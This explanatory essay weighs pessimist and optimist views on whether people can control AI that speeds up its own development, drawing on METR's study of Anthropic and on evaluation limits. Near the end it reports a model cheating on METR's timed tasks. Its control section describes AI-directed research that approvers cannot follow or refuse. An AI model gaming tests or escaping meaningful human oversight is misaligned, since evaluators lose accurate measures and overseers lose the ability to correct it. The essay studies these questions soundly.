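# Can people keep control of AI that improves itself faster than they can evaluate it? The pessimist and optimist positions

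## What it means for AI to improve itself, and where pessimists and optimists part

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which are then better at building the next ones. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its history, but by late 2026 it partly describes ordinary work at the companies that make the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals use their current models to write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results to build the next one. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, studied this work at Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026).

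Some people who follow this work expect humans to lose control of it. Others expect humans to stay in charge and think the results could be very good. They agree on more of the facts than one might guess, and disagree mainly about what a person must do and understand to count as being in control.

### One cycle of AI development

Suppose a company wants its next model to handle long programming jobs better. The work goes roughly like this:

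1. Choose a direction. Someone decides that long programming jobs matter more right now than, say, better speech.
2. Propose a change. For instance, add a large set of practice problems whose answers a program can check automatically.
3. Run the experiment. Train one small model with the new problems and another without them, and keep everything else the same.
4. Judge the result. Compare the scores, then decide whether the difference is real, whether it will carry over to a much larger model, and whether the change did harm elsewhere.
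5. Train and release the successor. The changes that survive go into a large and expensive training run. The company tests the new model and gives it to its own staff, and perhaps later to the public.

AI models now do a good part of the work in the middle three steps. Much of it is repetitive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes researchers adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and comparing outputs. Choosing the direction still looks like a human job. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and now works at OpenAI, suspects in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that company leaders set the broad objectives and researchers turn them into tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of the large training run without people, CNA reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up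 its own development?* (2026) summarises METR's view as human researchers being in control and AI working largely as a research assistant, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

In judging results, it is easy to hand over to AI the job of running a test and adding up the score, but harder to hand over deciding what should count as a good score, and people still do most of that work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed programs that revise their own prompts, memory or code, and concluded that even the most sophisticated depend on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people devised. Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning errors, and their revisions can make an answer worse.

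The process becomes recursive when the new model takes over from the old one in steps 2 to 4 of the next cycle. The models behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic were internal, so a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has used it. The term "self-improvement" is a bit loose, because a model in this process usually contributes to a different model that replaces it, rather than rewriting itself.

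### From the ultraintelligent machine to the present

The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated 1965). Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

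People often quote the passage without that condition, but Good had already considered control a few years earlier. Good (1962) suggested letting a machine improve itself, and building only one such machine, under United Nations control. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use, an early form of the worry that people might not understand the resulting machines.

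The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into premises:

- AI of at least human level will arrive before long.
- Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
- Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Good's reasoning supports the last step. If people can design a machine smarter than they are, that machine is a better designer than people, so it can design something smarter than people could, and therefore smarter than itself. The same goes for its successor. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The argument therefore allows for people deciding against the process, and much of the later dispute is about whether they can still do so once it is under way.

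Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then run faster on them. Neither explosion implies the other. If speed doubles with every two years of work as the machines experience it, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out unlimited doublings. Chalmers also lists two early forecasts that proved wrong. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021, an estimate that Yudkowsky later abandoned.

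Yudkowsky (2001) called the self-improving machine "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to design benevolent systems. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Such a system would start weak, working first on small parts of itself with simple performance measures that its programmers supplied, and would take on larger parts as its understanding grew. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same term for a machine that creates a smarter version of itself, with each round quicker than the one before, but he thought the transition to superintelligence would matter just as much if it were gradual.

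Like Yudkowsky's young seed AI, today's systems rely on measures that people supply, but they otherwise resemble it little. According to Zhang and colleagues, the strictest version of self-improving AI was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Practical systems accept changes that score better on tests instead of requiring proof.

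People now use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than any of these definitions allows, and they disagree about whether it has begun partly because they mean different things by it. CNA and The Indian Express reserve the phrase for AI that builds its successor without human intervention. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a "larval version" of it, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that a takeoff towards fully automated AI research is happening.

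### Weak and strong recursion

Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps make better versions of itself while people direct the work. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball knows of no historical example, and even humans don't qualify, because parents don't design their children's brains. Ball takes METR's study as good evidence that weak recursion is under way at Anthropic, and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion there or at OpenAI.

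Weak recursion can still be fast. Ball himself thinks it could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any yet seen. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company could therefore speed up a great deal while people still direct everything, and calling the recursion weak does not address worries about speed.

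The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used "weak" and "strong" differently before Ball did. In a 2015 taxonomy that Zhang and colleagues describe, Yampolskiy calls self-improvement weak when a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and strong when it gets better at improving. Ball's distinction depends instead on who is directing the work. An AI that made a company's research methods much better, on instructions from the company's scientists, would be strong in Yampolskiy's sense and weak in Ball's. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have Ball's meaning.

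### Three things that "control" can mean

Ball wants people to stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". What would the fact consist of? At least three abilities go under the name:

- Setting goals: choosing what AI development aims at, including what it should avoid.
- Understanding: knowing enough about the work, and about the system that comes out of it, to judge them.
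- Stopping: being able to halt the work, withhold a model or go back to an earlier one.

A person can have one of these without the others. An investor can set a laboratory's goals without understanding any of its chemistry, and a fire inspector can close a factory without having a say in its purpose. But each kind of control is less useful without the others. The power to stop is little use to someone who can't tell when to use it, and setting a goal does little if no one can check whether the work still serves it. Writers pick different items from the list, often without saying so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes control as the capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. That definition leaves out setting goals, whereas Ball's argument depends on who specifies the tasks.

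Suppose an AI system decides which weaknesses of the current model to work on, proposes changes, runs and scores the experiments, and prepares the training run. At each step it sends a summary to an engineer. She cannot follow the summaries, so she approves every one. Under these definitions, it is unclear whether her approval makes this weak recursion.

By Ball's definitions it does not. The AI plans and executes the work, and the engineer's approval does not direct it. She provides only nominal oversight, which means approving work that she cannot in practice understand or refuse. She may have written the original goal, but she cannot tell whether the work still serves it. She can stop the work, but nothing she reads could give her a reason to. In cases like this, approval is a formality if nothing the approver could have noticed would have led her to say no.

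The case is harder to judge if the engineer still can't follow the steps, but her company wrote a precise goal, and a separate team tests the new model on tasks the team chooses and may reject it before anyone uses it. Patients are in roughly this position with surgeons. They can't follow the operation, but they chose to have it and can tell whether they can walk afterwards. Ball's two definitions don't settle this case, because the AI plans and carries out the work while people set the aim and judge the product. Optimists are inclined to call this control. Pessimists doubt that judging the product is enough when it may be more capable than the people testing it, and they doubt that a company in a hurry would wait for the tests.

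### How fast, and whether people can control it

In the debate over control, a pessimist doubts that people can keep control of self-improving AI, and an optimist expects that they can. Neither term refers to how fast AI will improve, although some writers use "optimist" for a person who expects fast progress. Transformer does, and so counts Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, among the optimists. Yet Davidson sounds worried about the effects of fast progress. The earlier Transformer article reports that he has called a great speed-up a "big game changer in the bad direction".

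Sienicki and Sienicki give a compact way to keep the two questions apart. Let C_AI(t) stand for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the capacity of people and institutions to keep it in check. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

A forecast of how fast AI will improve isn't enough to predict whether people can control it. Speed is how steeply C_AI rises, while control depends on whether the gap G is small enough to be safe. If C_AI rises faster than C_control, the gap widens but may still be safe, and a gap that stays constant may have been unsafe all along. The formula is only shorthand, because there is no agreed way to measure C_AI or C_control.

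All four combinations of answers are possible, though the sources support some more firmly than others. Ball thinks very rapid gains are possible and would respond with outside evaluators inside the companies, disclosure of incidents, strong security and audits. He opposes a ban on using AI to build AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same METR study very differently in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He would expect it to go badly and probably kill everyone, although he allows that the companies could stop or the estimates could be wrong.

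Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, is among those who expect slower progress. He told Transformer that data shortages would stretch the process over several more years. His forecast concerns only speed, but Transformer adds in the article's subtitle that a slowdown "could be a good thing", presumably because it leaves more time to prepare. Sienicki and Sienicki describe, as a possibility rather than a prediction, how slow progress could still end in a loss of control as people delegate more, institutions come to depend on AI, and human agency shrinks without any sudden leap.

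| | People can keep control | People lose control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI improves fast | Ball | Zvi |
| AI improves slowly | Transformer's article on data limits comes nearest | Sienicki and Sienicki, as a possibility |

The two questions are connected because faster progress leaves less time for evaluation. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each model does more of the work, so the next arrives sooner, and less time remains to verify that a model is safe before it helps build another. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, warning in its framework for assessing new models that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

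### The two positions and the worry they share

Pessimists argue that as AI does more of the research, human checking becomes the slowest step, and a developer with competitors has a reason to remove it. Without that checking, they say, people no longer understand the work well enough to judge it or to know when to stop it, so they lose control of it.

Optimists argue that AI can do most of the work while people keep setting its goals, judging its results and rejecting what they don't want. If people keep doing this, faster AI research can bring better medicine, safer software and other gains, and people can arrange to share those gains.

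Both sides worry that AI systems may improve faster than anyone can find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and whether their work is sound. Developers would then build the next model by relying on one that no one had properly evaluated.

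## How much AI already speeds up its own development, and whether the gains compound

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the reason for most of the speedup. It found nothing that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next 12 months. METR was quite unsure about all of these conclusions.

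If new tools let a company's staff work twice as fast from then on, but never any faster, the gains don't compound. They compound only if each better model brings the next one sooner, by enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find. METR's study is mostly about the size of the speed-up so far, and there is much less evidence on whether the gains compound.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let them see, which included scores for internal models, records of training efficiency, figures for computing power ("compute") and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for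 METR and did some of the analysis. METR believed these two knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration, but relying on them made METR dependent on the company it was studying. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and credit for using them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

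METR plotted the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models by date and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, so that models from different years can be compared on one scale. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

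METR gave two ranges. The 95% confidence interval for the slope of the index is 1.5–2.8x, which covers statistical uncertainty in that one measurement. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews and non-public evidence, is "around twice", though its staff would not be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Zvi also calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to it.

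METR's finding depends heavily on three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Shortly before METR's study came out, Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7x in the technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Those internal models kept improving after the jump in progress that came with the model Claude Mythos. This makes it harder to argue that progress jumped only once and otherwise continued at its old rate, which Zvi says one could still argue from the public models alone.

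METR also checked Anthropic's public claim, made in its August risk report, that the speed-up was "less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The claim was therefore true, but most readers would have assumed a lower figure. In a companion review quoted by KSL, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic has since stated that it has reached its own threshold for fast progress.

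### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Training with more compute is the usual way to get a better model, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the faster progress. Anthropic had been using more compute each year since before October 2025, and steady growth helps explain the old pace rather than the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR thinks none of them explains why it has lasted.

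METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic now moves 1.9 times as fast as before, it has gained 0.9 of its old pace, about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. By this simple arithmetic, AI alone would have brought the company to about 1.7 times its old pace.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not the whole preceding year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. This weakens one of the public arguments for AI as the cause. Rodriguez points out that the speed-up started at about the time when Claude, Anthropic's family of models, became able to write code by itself for hours, but the timing is weaker evidence if something else caused much of the early speed-up. METR's account is right only if the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew.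 That could well have happened, but readers mostly have to trust METR on this.

Staff testimony suggests the same, but it is hard to interpret. One researcher told METR that Anthropic finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make a company faster by the same factor.

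Suppose a researcher needs 12 hours to code an experiment that then runs for 48 hours. If AI cuts the coding to one hour, she may honestly report that she codes 12 times as fast, but the whole job goes from 60 hours to 49, a speedup of about 1.2 times. She can gain more by starting other experiments while she waits, but only if there are enough computers to run them and enough good ideas to test.

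Researchers had already questioned an earlier Anthropic survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asks what question the staff answered and how long they spent on it, and calls on the company to state its own view with a precise definition. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains from AI, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

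Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate the gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that this implies a researcher's total output at least doubled under every standard economic model he tried. In a simplified version, if coding makes up a third of research, and research output grows as the amount of code to the power of one third, then eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI often writes longer code than it needs to, which would make the gain smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

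These measures make a substantial AI contribution plausible, but none is good enough to establish the 80% figure. They are also consistent with METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by working on its own.

### Whether the pace has really doubled

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI and compute, thinks the same scores show a smaller speedup. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before after accounting for that jump.

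A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analysed the preview version of Mythos, which Anthropic announced two months after releasing Opus 4.6. It put the jump at more than eight months of ordinary progress, so Anthropic was about six months ahead of schedule. At the invented old rate of 10 points a year, six months is 5 points. Subtracting those from the 19 points gained in the past year leaves 14, or 1.4 times the old pace. Ord may have done the calculation differently, but this shows how much one model can matter when the period is only a year long.

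Ord's subtraction is reasonable if Mythos was unlike any earlier model. But if some of Anthropic's older models also jumped ahead because of bigger training runs, the earlier trend already includes such jumps, and removing them only from the recent period makes the speed-up look too small.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR said the redacted evidence made its staff take the doubling more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly always got about the same answer. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a partial check on public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but came away convinced.

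The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR noted that it might be overestimating because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against its rivals' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its recent pace came from reaching a level that others had already shown to be possible, and a company loses that source of speed once it is in front.

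The baseline may also have been high. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration across the field on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The first of these appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so a doubling at Anthropic may come on top of an earlier rise in pace.

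A more basic limit is that the index covers only tasks that are easy to grade. METR restricts its claim to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that "messy" tasks, whose aims are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. The gap between passing automatic tests and producing acceptable work can be large. In a March 2026 study that appears in METR's *Notes*, the people in charge of the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

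Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR observed that the rise in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, while AI has begun to help with famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index can miss this kind of progress if all its questions are easier than the work that matters. For AI research, though, the focus on gradable tasks probably makes the systems look more capable than they are, because running an experiment is easier to grade than choosing one or judging its result.

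METR's confidence about compute applies to training, but companies also spend compute on running their models, which could affect the result in two ways. A model often does better on a test if it gets more time to work on each task, so a company can raise its scores by spending more without building a better model. AI research assistants also cost money for every hour they run, so if the speed-up comes from running many more of them each month, it could level off when the budget does. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute on their own AI as ordinary users can, and therefore get much more out of the same models. METR had figures for what agents spent on sample tasks and for Anthropic's total spending on agents, so its staff could look into both possibilities, but outsiders can't repeat the check.

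Most of the replies to METR's critics have the same problem. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

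McCandlish's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help people do it. But readers still can't tell whether the hidden evidence is as strong as METR thinks. METR's own team disagreed about some of it, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. From the public evidence alone, readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and both 1.4x and 2x are believable, but how much of the speed-up is due to AI is much less certain.

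### What it means for Claude to lead a quarter of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude leads a piece of work when it does the work end to end with people supervising, a level Anthropic calls AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any tendency of Claude to overrate its own part would inflate these figures.

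The share of work that AI does differs from the speed-up it produces. If Claude needed no time for the 26% that it led, and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach 1.9 times, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.4 times as fast. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same and that tasks can't overlap, but it agrees with METR's finding that most of the benefit comes from assistance. It also shows why the last part of the work matters so much. If 90% of the work took no time, research could go at most ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before.

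The index also doesn't show whether Claude leads the work that matters most, and METR found that people are still needed for the most important contributions to model training. A quarter of the work could be mostly routine tasks, which a company would presumably hand over first.

The rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months is still very fast. In a passage quoted by Zvi, Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI and careers, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That projection assumes the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which may not be true if Anthropic handed over the easiest quarter of the tasks first.

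### How compounding works

A small model makes it clearer what compounding requires. Let E be the total research effort that has gone into AI so far, and let A be research output, meaning here how much research AI can do in a month. Suppose that

A = E^r.

The number r measures how much output grows as total effort grows. If r is 1, doubling total effort doubles output. If r is 0.5, doubling output takes four times the total effort, because good ideas get harder to find. If r is 2, increasing total effort by about 41% is enough to double output.

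Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort. Two things change each time A doubles:

- The next doubling needs more effort than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r).
- AI is twice as productive, so the effort arrives twice as fast.

Dividing the effort by the speed at which it arrives shows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. Everything depends on whether this is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

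| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Months for the first three doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| 1 | as long | 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48 |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the 12 months are arbitrary and nobody knows the value of r for AI research or whether it stays the same as AI improves.

Even in the middle row, growth is very fast, with output doubling every year without end. In the bottom row, AI does all of its own research and progress still slows down, so full automation isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. In the top row, the doublings get so short that an unlimited number of them would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so eventually r would have to fall or something else would have to run out.

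Chalmers' speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is more extreme than the top row. It is possible only if every doubling takes the same amount of work, which in this model would require r to be infinite. Rodriguez describes a similar sequence for Anthropic if the speed-up keeps climbing: two years' worth of progress in one year, then in six months, three months and six weeks. If two years' worth of old progress counts as one doubling, her sequence also depends on improvements never getting harder to find. Halving the time at every step is a strong assumption, but she offers the sequence as a possibility, and a milder version would still be very fast.

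The model also leaves out everything research needs besides effort. Experiments need computers, and a cleverer researcher can't make a training run finish much sooner on the same machines. Suppose that, because of shortages like this, doubling AI's ability makes effective effort arrive only 2^a times as fast, where a is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter only if a times r is greater than 1. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes exactly as long as the last, and the explosive top row becomes a steady 12, 12, 12.

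Whether the gains compound therefore depends partly on bottlenecks. METR's staff looked for limits on new algorithms, compute for training and experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. That is a reason to think the model's *a* won't soon become very small. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

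We can't determine r from METR's measurements, because one change of slope is compatible with any row of the table. Progress that once took 24 months now takes 12, but this doesn't show that each step takes half as long as the last. The formula assumes that AI supplies the effort, whereas people did most of the work in the earlier period, and growth in compute contributed throughout. Points on a benchmark index also aren't doublings of research output.

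Better evidence of compounding would be a slope that keeps getting steeper. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks the speed-up itself may be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Published estimates have risen from Anthropic's figure of at least 1.5x for Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7x for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9x, but this doesn't show that the pace rose by the same amount over those weeks. Anthropic's figure is a minimum, and METR got from 1.7x to 1.9x by adding more models.

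### Reasons to doubt a runaway loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research. The note asks whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, which is close to asking whether a times r is greater than 1. Treating this as a question of economics is useful because it separates faster research from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. AI can make research much faster even when the feedback is too weak to keep the pace rising.

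In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to produce such an explosion. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because a weak loop can still double a company's pace, especially while the company keeps adding staff and computers. But Naam's estimate is evidence against the idea that such a doubling leads to a runaway process.

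Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, describes AI self-improvement as "lossy". He means that AI helps build its successors, but some of the possible gain is lost along the way. For example, an assistant may propose a hundred experiments that mostly repeat each other, or a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In the model above, such losses make r or a smaller. Lambert and Naam both accept that AI contributes to its own development and that progress could be fast.

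The people who made these three arguments did so before METR's November study, and none of them appears to have replied to it since. They might not need to change much, because METR measured a speed-up and their arguments are about whether it compounds. But the study surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3x this year and afterwards said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. The doubling METR found would not be enough for that by itself, since a year at a steady twice the old pace would bring only two years' worth of progress. The pace would have to keep rising, or superintelligence would have to be closer than most people had thought.

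The next year of benchmark scores should help show which view is right. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old pace, Naam and Lambert's doubts about a runaway loop will look justified. If the pace reaches three or four times the old one without a matching rise in compute, it will be much harder to dismiss the view that the gains compound. This test will work only if the benchmarks are still hard enough to tell the new models apart.

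## How improvement can outrun evaluation

Pessimists and optimists both worry that AI may improve faster than anyone can evaluate it. Besides scoring a model on benchmarks, evaluators look for dangerous abilities, read records of what the model did on long tasks, try to provoke bad behaviour, and check the developer's argument that the model is safe.

Evaluation can fall behind in three ways. Evaluators can run out of time because the next model arrives before they have finished evaluating the last one. Their tests can stop giving usable measurements. Or they can have enough time and a clear score but not understand the model's work well enough to say whether it is sound. These problems need different remedies. Hiring more evaluators, for example, does little to fix a test whose questions have become too easy.

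### When the next model arrives first

Suppose a full evaluation takes three months and starts the day a model finishes training. If a company finishes a new model every six months, the evaluators report about three months before the next one arrives. If it finishes one every six weeks, two newer models already exist when the evaluators report. The evaluated model may have helped build both, and if it tends to write insecure code, that code could already be part of the software that trained them.

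With more teams, the company could evaluate every model, but each report would still come 13 weeks after the model was finished. The company could also wait for each evaluation to end before using the model in its research. But if building a successor takes six weeks, the company would spend more than twice as long waiting as building.

The release interval alone can be misleading, though. Splitting a year's progress into eight small releases instead of two big ones doesn't in itself make evaluation harder, since each model differs less from the one before. How far AI advances during an evaluation matters more. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, three months now bring as much progress as 5.7 months used to. An evaluation would have to be finished in about seven weeks to be as up to date as a three-month one used to be.

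Thorough outside reviews already take about as long as the time between some model releases. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, at least ten weeks after the report. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by late November, when Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* collected users' reactions to it.

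Governments that rely on published summaries are further behind. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why the International AI Safety Report needed an update within its first year. Since the start of 2025, the best systems' scores had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields.

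Evaluators can save time by starting early, as METR did when it assessed GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. Testing before release does less to protect the development process, where the developer may use a model well before releasing it.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

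P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The curve is easy to place if the model passes many short tasks and fails many long ones. But suppose the longest tasks in the set are 20 that take 24 hours each, and b is 1. A model that completes 10 of them has a horizon of 24 hours, one that completes 16 has a horizon of 96 hours, and one that completes 18 has a horizon of 216 hours. Going from 16 to 18 successes more than doubles the estimate, because the curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond that of any task the model attempted.

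This is roughly what happened to METR. In January 2026 it enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

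Cheating made the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) gave three values:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
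| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating attempts as failures can underrate a model that might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement.

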